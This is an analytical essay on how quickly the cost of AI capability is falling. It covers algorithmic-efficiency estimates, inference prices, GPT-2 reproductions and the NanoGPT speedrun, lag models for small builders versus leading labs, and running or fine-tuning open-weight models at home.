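To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance and ask how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply:

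44 × 11 = 484

So matching AlexNet in 2019 would have taken about 1/484 of the original hardware cost, if hardware had kept to that pace.

Algorithmic progress is usually estimated to cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability by a factor of three each year. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs it with an estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 each year. Together, these make a given capability about 3.9 times cheaper to train each year.

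Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher and much less certain figure. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks. The researchers therefore combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

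*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Take a family of models that a developer trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The differences in capability between them give *k*.
2. Use *k* to work out *b* for each of the best-performing models.
3. Measure how fast *b* rises over time. The answer was 0.297 a year.
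4. Convert this into a saving in compute. With an average *k* of 0.168, the yearly factor is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

Only three families had enough data for the first step, with four models in each. All three were versions of Llama, Meta's series of open-weight models, and the results differed greatly between them.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
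|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

If *k* is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the progress. That is why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a high figure. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that figure but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, where a factor of 1 means no improvement.

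The formula also assumes that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If better methods help large training runs more than small ones, a rate measured on leading models would be too high for a hobbyist's model.

### Catching up is faster than leading

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from measuring two different things. One is how much further better methods can take a leading developer with the same compute. The other, called catch-up progress, is how soon a follower can match last year's best model with less compute. The follower has the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and it may also know how the leader achieved it. It can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

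Researchers can measure catch-up directly by finding the least compute anyone had used to reach a given score by each date, then fitting a line through those points. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They considered the method unreliable.

The same approach shows costs falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released from 2023 to 2025 when capability is measured by the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lower figure is the median across capability levels, and the higher one is a weighted average. For individual levels, the factor ranges from 2 to almost 30,000 a year.

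Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the progress behind these numbers. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. It costs about the same per word but writes many more words, so its higher running cost offsets some of the saving in training.

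The estimates differ for several reasons:

- **Stages of training.** The threefold estimate covers pretraining only. The catch-up figures compare finished models, so they also include gains from later training, such as teaching a model to reason.
- **Distillation.** Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute behind the stronger model doesn't appear in the smaller model's total. The catch-up figures include them.
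- **Errors in the data.** Catch-up estimates keep only the model with the lowest compute at each level, so a single figure that is too low can set the trend. A couple of wrong entries were enough to produce a rate of about 200 times a year before someone corrected them.
- **Choice of tests.** Developers of newer models have had more chance to prepare for current benchmarks, which makes progress look faster.

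For a developer following the leaders, the cost of a given capability probably falls more than threefold a year. Roughly tenfold is a reasonable guess, though the data are also consistent with a figure several times higher or lower. Part of that decline depends on using other developers' models, and those developers can withdraw access.

### The price of running a model

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. A lower price per token may not make an answer cheaper, however, because a reasoning model may use far more tokens to answer the same question.

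In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the price of completing a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. They then estimated how fast the price fell for a fixed score. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

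| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× |

The software result comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

Some of the decline has nothing to do with technology, because a company facing new competitors may accept less profit. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of running them. For these models, the price of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Dividing by an estimate of hardware progress leaves a fall of about threefold a year due to better methods.

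The rate of decline also varies widely by level of performance. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A modest capability that is already cheap therefore gets cheaper more slowly than the average rate.

Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the cost of matching an older score falls. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its most expensive setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Gundlach and colleagues also found that roughly half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending on inference.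 A hobbyist with a fixed budget gets last year's performance for much less, but may fall further behind the best available to someone who can pay for it.

### From $3 million to $3,000

Watson's servers would have cost an outside buyer about $3 million. For the same job to cost $3,000, the price has to fall a thousandfold. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes

3 / log₁₀(*r*)

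years, since a thousandfold fall is three tenfold falls.

| What falls | Rate | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price, long-run average | Tenfold every 4 years | 12 |
| Hardware price, AI Impacts | Tenfold every 10–16 years | 30–48 |
| Hardware price, Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.49× a year (1.36–1.66×) | 17 (14–22) |
| Training compute, *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× a year | 6.3 |
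| Training compute, Ho and colleagues | 6× a year | 3.9 |
| Training compute, catch-up | 16–60× a year | 1.7–2.5 |
| Inference price, Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10× a year | 3–4.3 |

If hardware prices had fallen at the old rate, a machine as fast as Watson's would have cost about $3,000 by 2023, 12 years after the *Jeopardy!* match. If they had fallen tenfold every 12 years, it would still have cost $300,000.

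If hardware follows Epoch AI's trend and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes 4.6 years, compared with 17 from hardware alone. The rapid fall that the cheap-hardware argument relies on therefore comes mainly from better methods, which Moravec's price forecasts left out.

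### A real case: GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has since matched its largest version twice with small public programs, llm.c and nanochat, so we can compare the cost of the same capability at several dates.

| Date | Project | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
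| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 Nvidia H100s | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 Nvidia H100s | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 Nvidia H100s | 2.02 | $24 | $48 |

The 2024 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation for January, which found that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The March figure comes from the *nanochat* project page. Two weaker sources, a machine-written summary by RepoPilot and a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, report a later record of 1.65 hours. At $24 an hour, that run would cost about $40.

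Nearly all of the saving across the last three rows, which use the same kind of machine, came from better software, methods and data rather than cheaper hardware. Between 2024 and March 2026, the training time fell 12-fold, while the hourly rent fell from $28 to $24, a factor of 1.2. Switching the training data to an Nvidia dataset called ClimbMix helped cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

The effect of hardware is harder to separate from that of software and data in the earlier years. From 2019 to 2024, the hourly price fell ninefold and the number of hours fell sevenfold. Tom's Hardware mostly credited the newer chips, but software and data were improving too. For the whole seven-year period, Epoch AI's older trend for machine-learning GPUs implies, as a rough guide, that hardware became about ten times better value. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 900-fold, so everything else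 contributed a factor of about 90, or 1.9 a year.

That is well below the usual estimate. If the cost had fallen 3.9-fold a year, matching GPT-2 in 2026 would have cost about $3. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 is weak by current standards. The nanochat page compares talking to such a model with talking to a kindergartener, and Gundlach and colleagues also found the slowest declines at the lowest level of performance. Another reason may be that few people worked on making GPT-2 cheaper until it became a competition. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, thinks that his 2.5-fold figure is too low and that large savings are still possible.

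### What the speedrun adds

The NanoGPT speedrun holds the hardware fixed at eight H100 GPUs. Contributors compete to be the fastest to train the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to a set accuracy at predicting text. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 36 people submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. At $24 an hour for the eight GPUs, the cost of the run fell from $18 to 57 cents.

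The improvement averaged about 6.5-fold a year over those 22 months, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but it was much faster at first. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at 3 minutes by January 2025, which means training became 15 times faster in the first eight months and only about twice as fast again in the next 14. Much of the early gain came from adding many known improvements to a program that lacked them. A rate measured during that stage would badly overstate later progress.

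Newer chips halved the training time for the same small model but did not lower the cost. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run on eight of Nvidia's older A100s. The equivalent run on H100s took 45 minutes, which at $28 an hour comes to $21.

Some discoveries from the speedrun carry over to much larger models. One is Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training, which the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. Karpathy adapted most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but other speedrun methods did not help his larger model, and he found that settings tuned on small models could be wrong for bigger ones.

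Like most published training costs, the $48 covers only the final run. It leaves out Karpathy's failed experiments, the work of the speedrun's contributors and the cost of preparing the data.

### Is hardware getting cheaper for individuals?

Renting is the cheapest way for most individuals to use data-centre chips. Eight H100s at $26,000 each would cost $208,000, before the rest of the server. At $24 an hour, the same money would rent them continuously for almost a year. The nanochat run would take eight times as long on a single rented H100, about 16 hours, but would still cost roughly $48.

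Rents for these chips have fallen much more slowly than the headline trend suggests. Karpathy's figures imply that an H100 rented for $3.50 an hour in 2024 and about $3 in early 2026, a drop of 14% in roughly a year and a half. Two quoted prices are weak evidence of a market trend, but the purchase price of the H100 has also fallen slowly. Users can pay much less if they accept that the provider may interrupt their work, and the March nanochat run costs about $15 on those terms.

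Graphics cards for home computers are a separate market, and a memory shortage could push up their prices even while data-centre chips become better value. Each card needs its own fast memory, and memory makers also supply AI data centres, which can outbid home buyers when memory is scarce. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory size was already growing more slowly than speed. It has doubled about every 3.3 years, while speed per chip at the precisions common in AI has doubled in less than two. Hobbyists often need memory more than speed, because a model's parameters have to fit in memory for it to run quickly. We therefore can't tell from Epoch AI's 49% figure whether a home graphics card was better value in 2026 than the year before.

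## Does cheaper compute let small builders catch up with the leaders?

Cheaper compute eventually lets small builders match each old capability, but it probably won't let those who train their own models catch up with the leading developers, who get the same savings and have kept raising their budgets. On plausible figures, a hobbyist with $10,000 will have to wait 5 to 13 years to train a model as good as today's best, and longer to match next year's. The difference in quality can still shrink on tasks where performance has an upper limit.

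### One fall in cost, two effects

Suppose the cost of training falls threefold in a year. A hobbyist with $10,000 can now train a model that cost $30,000 last year (the access effect), and a leading developer with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $3 billion (the performance effect). The leader can still buy 100,000 times as much compute as the hobbyist.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives reasons to expect the largest investors to find new capabilities first. If everyone has the same chips and methods, whoever spends the most gets the best model. Some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appear after a fairly small increase in compute. When better efficiency first makes such an ability possible, only the largest spenders can reach it, and they may be the only ones who have it until costs fall further.

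Large investors have also increased their budgets, with AI companies' investment rising about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. These companies can hire many of the researchers who discover better methods, and companies that design their own chips, as Google does, probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

### How long does a hobbyist have to wait?

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and the day a given group can have it too. For someone who trains from scratch, it depends on four quantities:

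- *B*, the leader's training budget now;
- *b*, the small builder's budget, which stays fixed;
- *g*, the rate at which training a given capability gets cheaper;
- *s*, the rate at which the leader's budget grows.

Both rates are continuous, so a threefold fall each year means *g* = ln 3, or about 1.10.

1. In year *t*, the leader spends *B*e^(*st*) on its best model.
2. After a further *τ* years, training a model that good costs *B*e^(*st*) × e^(−*gτ*).
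3. The small builder can afford it once this cost has fallen to *b*.

Setting the cost equal to *b* and taking logarithms gives

lag = (ln(*B*/*b*) + *st*) / *g*

For *B*, we can use the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues projected for the largest training run at the start of 2027. They put GPT-4's final run at about $40 million in 2023, so spending would have to grow roughly 2.4-fold a year to reach the projected $1 billion, which makes *s* about 0.88. With *b* = $10,000, the leader has 100,000 times as much money, and ln(100,000) is 11.5. If costs fall threefold a year, the lag starts at 11.5 / 1.10 = 10.5 years.

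| Yearly fall in training cost | Lag now | Added each year | Lag five years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (matching GPT-2) | 12.6 years | 1.0 years | 17.3 years |
| 3× (better methods only) | 10.5 years | 0.8 years | 14.5 years |
| 4.5× (the same, plus cheaper chips) | 7.7 years | 0.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, methods only) | 6.4 years | 0.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 10× (rough guess for followers) | 5.0 years | 0.4 years | 6.9 years |

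At the threefold rate, the hobbyist matches the best model of late 2026 in 2037 and the best model of late 2027 almost two years later. The hobbyist takes 1.8 years to cover each year of the leader's progress.

Raising a hobbyist's budget from $10,000 to $100,000 shortens the lag only from 10.5 years to 8.4, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget. The growth of the leader's budget matters more over time. If the leader's budget stopped growing, the lag for a hobbyist with $10,000 would stay at 10.5 years. If the leader's budget grew 3.57-fold a year, the lag would lengthen by about 1.2 years each year.

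GPT-3 gives a rough check. Training it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. If costs had continued to fall threefold a year, training a model as good as GPT-3 would have cost $10,000 around the start of 2026, 5.6 years after its release. That is much shorter than 10.5 years because the leader's budget was much smaller in 2020.

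The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant and apply equally to large and small training runs, and that the hobbyist learns of every improvement as soon as the leader does. It also leaves out open-weight models and distillation, which can greatly shorten the wait for anyone willing to build on existing models. The $10,000 covers only the final training run. If it also had to cover experiments, and the whole project used four times as much compute as the final run, the lag would be 11.7 years.

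### The lag can grow while the gap in performance shrinks

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that builders with small, fixed budgets will nearly catch up with the leaders. It assumes that each year hardware improves 1.4-fold, methods improve 2.8-fold and the leader's investment grows 3.57-fold. Under the lag formula, these rates lengthen the lag by about 0.9 years each year. The paper's conclusion can still hold because it is about the gap in model performance, not the lag in years.

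Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They take its relationship with training compute *C* from earlier research on how models improve with scale:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute reduces the first term, but each further reduction takes a larger increase in compute. No amount of compute reduces the 1.7. In their example, both builders start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 per model while the other's budget grows. Working through the formula gives these gaps:

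| Years from start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even as the leader's budget grows unrealistically large. After twenty years, the leader would be spending about as much as the world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also tried stopping the growth in investment after five years, but this made little difference to the gap because the leader was already getting very little for the extra money.

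The timing is much less certain than the direction. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three. Evidence from real models is also limited. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap in test scores between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive.

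### What counts as catching up?

Loss is hard to translate into usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, shows that whether small builders catch up depends on how we measure performance. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run, provided the small builder's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. The leader gets near the limit first and can then barely improve, and the small builder eventually gets near it too.

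Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A program can't win more than 100% of its games against people, so extra computing power no longer helps there. But chess programs can still get stronger relative to one another, and there a developer with more compute may stay ahead.

The same thing happens with long tasks. Suppose a task consists of many steps, an AI system must get every one right, and its chance of an error is the same at each step. With an error rate of *ε*, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

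*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *ε*)

A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The two systems score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the második can do tasks ten times as long. A programmer who checks the code every few hours might barely notice the difference, but someone who wants to leave the system working alone for a week would notice it immediately.

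The leader usually keeps an advantage on measures without an upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap disappears only if performance rises more slowly than ln(ln *C*), where *C* is compute. This function grows so slowly that increasing compute ten-billionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ operations, raises it only from 3.83 to 4.24. Many measures that people care about, such as the length of task a system can complete, seem to rise much faster.

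Small builders can benefit when a model becomes good enough for a task well before it is perfect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a voice-controlled program that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands. Once it recognises them reliably, a better speech model adds nothing. Programs that identify handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has hardly any room to improve on a hobbyist's version.

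Markets where only the best product wins have the opposite effect. In financial trading, a program slightly faster than its competitors may take most of the profit. In court, a slightly better argument may win the case. A hobbyist whose system is 99% as good may get nothing. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building a model into software that people already use and would find hard to replace.

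### Is hardware or software the last obstacle?

The lag formula assumes that money buys capability, which was much less clear in 2010. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if human-level AI depended on hardware and what would happen if it depended on software.

Suppose researchers know roughly how to write a human-level AI and are only waiting for a powerful enough computer. They will build the first one as soon as anyone can afford the hardware, so it will occupy one of the largest machines of the day. There will be little computing power left over to run copies.

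If software is the last obstacle to advanced AI, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there will be enough computing power to run many copies of the AI, which is the hardware overhang Bostrom worried about.

Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, is mainly about how suddenly AI would advance rather than who would own it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* is more relevant to access. With an overhang, many powerful systems would probably exist soon after the first, but without one, the first might be very expensive, so such systems would remain rare for a while.

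A few owners could control a large number of systems. Cheap hardware would let many people use the discovery only if they learned what it was. If one company kept it secret, all the copies might run in its data centres.

In 2010, Sandberg had a good deal of evidence that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had increased a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. He suggested that the important ideas were rare and had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working for ten. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers of the time also suspected software was the bottleneck.

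The hardware description better fits training in 2026. Leading developers spend heavily on larger runs because extra compute reliably improves their models. According to Fogelson and colleagues, revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the expense. Developers would have little reason to spend $1 billion on a training run if the field were only waiting for one missing idea.

Software still matters a great deal. By the usual estimate, better methods each year triple what a given amount of training compute can achieve, which is more than the leader gains from a 2.4-fold increase in spending. Researchers find many of those methods by running experiments, so software progress partly depends on hardware, and the two obstacles are harder to separate now than they were in 2010.

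*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that if training takes the most computing power, the same hardware can run many copies of the model once training ends. Large developers are in roughly this position in 2026, but they own or rent the machines, so a hobbyist benefits from this overhang only if a developer sells access to the model. If the model is open-weight, the hobbyist can run it on other hardware instead.

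### Data, unpublished methods and large clusters

Besides compute and staff, a small builder needs data. General text is probably not the main problem, because a $10,000 training run can use only a small fraction of the text the leaders use, and public datasets such as the one behind nanochat are free. Specialist data is harder to get. A hobbyist who wants to train a medical model, for example, can't simply download a hospital's records.

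Companies with many users also have data that small developers lack. Tomasik attributes much of the quality of Google's search engine to its users, whose past searches include even obscure questions and spelling mistakes. If good public text ran short, such private data would matter more, although better methods also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Developers can generate training data with existing models, but this takes compute, which again favors those with larger budgets.

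Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle for small builders than data. OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, leading developers' methods then spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs. Unlike a start-up, a hobbyist usually can't hire someone from a leading developer.

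Secrecy lowers *g* for the follower in the lag formula. If the leaders withheld enough progress that the hobbyist's costs fell only twofold a year instead of threefold, the starting lag would rise from 10.5 years to 16.6. Fogelson and colleagues point out that small builders still catch up eventually on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress reaches everyone. That could take a hobbyist a very long time.

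Some improvements may also work better at larger scales. If a new method cuts a leader's compute needs by 90% but a hobbyist's by only 50%, the leader pulls further ahead even if it publishes the method. This has much the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget.

Needing a large cluster is mainly an obstacle for builders who don't want to wait for costs to fall. At $3 an hour for each chip, $1 billion would rent about 140,000 H100s for 100 days. A builder with that much money would still need to find that many chips in one place and keep them working together, which is a difficult engineering problem. At the same price, $10,000 rents a single machine with eight H100s for about 17 days. Once a hobbyist can afford to train a capability, they probably don't need a large cluster to do it.

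Paying more for compute is also a fairly small handicap. A hobbyist who pays twice as much as the leader for the same chips in effect has half the budget, which adds about 0.6 years to the lag at the threefold rate.

### Could one cheap insight overturn the ranking?

So far, we have assumed that progress comes in steps that everyone can use and that the leaders can always take further. A hobbyist might instead have one idea that makes most of the leaders' spending unnecessary. If the important ideas are rare and large teams are no better at finding them, as Sandberg suggested, a person working alone has at least some chance of finding one. Stuart Armstrong, whom Tomasik cites, thought that undiscovered mathematical insights might produce human-level AI very quickly.

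Tomasik thought cheaper compute was unlikely to let small builders catch up with the leaders. He believed even the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might cut error rates by only about half. He quotes Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference, and that getting a lot of details right mattered more.

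To match a $1 billion training run with $10,000, a hobbyist would need an insight that cuts training costs 100,000-fold. By Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so an advance of the size Tomasik describes would be worth a factor of about 90. That would still leave the hobbyist short by a factor of more than 1,000. At the threefold rate, the advance would move the hobbyist forward by about four years.

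The hobbyist would also have to recognise that the idea worked, which might be impossible without large-scale experiments. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as Karpathy found with some of the speedrun's improvements. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and he thinks some methods may work only at scales nobody has tried. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for such experiments as one of the strongest objections to the claim that software alone could drive very rapid progress.

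Keeping the lead would be even harder. A large developer that learned the method could apply it with 100,000 times as much compute. Developers of large models have already adopted Muon from the speedrun in this way. To stay ahead, the hobbyist would need to keep the method secret or work on a task where the first good system leaves little room for improvement.

However, an insight could change who has access to advanced AI without making a hobbyist the leader. If somebody published a method that cut training costs 100,000-fold, the leaders would soon use it to train better models than anyone else's. But anyone with $10,000 could also train a model as good as the best one available before the method was published, without waiting ten years.

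## What can one person build or run today?

A graphics card costing about $2,500 can run models that score as well on standard tests as the best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. Training such a model from scratch can cost more than $1 million in chip rental. Hobbyists avoid that cost because a company has already paid for the training and put the model online for anyone to download.

| Activity | What one person pays | What others have already paid for |
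|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model at home | About $2,500 for a graphics card, plus the rest of the PC | All of the training |
| Fine-tuning a mid-sized model | About $20 in rented chips for one run | Pretraining, and often the example answers |
| Building a system around commercial models | About $2,400 for one full test | The training of every model in the system |
| Pretraining from scratch | $48 to match GPT-2, over $1 million for a good home-sized model | Published methods and public datasets |

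### Running a model at home

A model runs quickly only if it fits in the graphics card's memory, so Epoch AI began by working out the largest model a gaming card can hold. Besides the parameters, the card has to store the model's record of the text so far (its cache) and some supporting software. Compressing the parameters to about four binary digits each saves a lot of space, with some loss of quality. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A model with 40 billion parameters needs

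40 billion × 0.54 bytes + 7.1 GB for the cache + 2.1 GB for software = 30.8 GB

so it just fits. The older RTX 4090 has 24 GB and can hold about 27 billion parameters.

Epoch AI then plotted the scores of the best home-sized models and the best models of any kind against their release dates, and measured the average lag between the two trends. It was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on the science test GPQA Diamond. These results overlap, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests. On LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the lag was 12.4 months.

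Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, although home-sized models were also improving faster there than the leading models, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80.

In July 2025, for example, Alibaba updated Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on the card. The new version scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, one point above OpenAI's o1 score from less than eight months earlier. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 69. On LM Arena, GPT-5 was 79 points ahead of the Alibaba model, which means users would prefer its answers about 61% of the time.

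Long answers are harder to handle at home because they take more memory and time. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length the cache grows to about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. CraftRigs (2026), a hardware site, reports that an RTX 5090 produces about 213 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would run at roughly a quarter of that speed, so a 20,000-token answer would take about six minutes. Models like Qwen3-30B-A3B are faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

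Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025. According to CraftRigs, the list price was still about $2,000 in February 2026, but the card was "nearly impossible to find" at that price. An RTX 4090 cost about $1,600. CraftRigs is a weak source for market prices, but its account fits the memory shortage described earlier.

Epoch AI's comparison stops in August 2025, but its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check for 2026. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. It scored 144.9, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. If people can download an equally good version, the home lag was still between 6 and 12 months. But this is only one model, and its score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

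### The best open-weight models need a bigger machine

Open-weight models too large for a gaming card are closer to the leaders. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best of them lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. They measured the lag for each day by taking the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and counting back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

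The test is lenient toward open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and they counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Under the lenient test, the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight models have since fallen slightly further behind.

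The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Leading developers also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, so the comparison omits them.

On more specialised tests, open-weight models are about half a year behind. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months as of October 2026, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly.

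Open models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much worse. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had reached 60 by June.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has released some of the largest open-weight models, with about a trillion parameters each. Even compressed, each takes up 540 GB, roughly 17 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, enough to hold one of these models. At the prices given earlier, the eight chips would cost about $208,000 to buy, or $72 to rent for a three-hour evening.

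A hobbyist can keep some of a model's parameters in a PC's ordinary memory, but it then runs much more slowly. Most people would do better to pay a hosting company by the token. The four-month lag therefore applies mostly to people who rent computing power. Someone who relies on a gaming card should expect a lag of 6 to 12 months.

### Fine-tuning a reasoning model for about $20

In early 2025, several groups showed that they could turn an ordinary open-weight model into a reasoning model very cheaply. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did it in four steps:

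1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer to each.
2. They discarded questions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then selected 1,000 difficult ones from 50 fields.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.
4. When the finished model tried to stop reasoning, they could add the word "Wait" to make it continue, and it sometimes found its own mistake.

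The fine-tuning took 7 GPU-hours, or about $21 at $3 an hour.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
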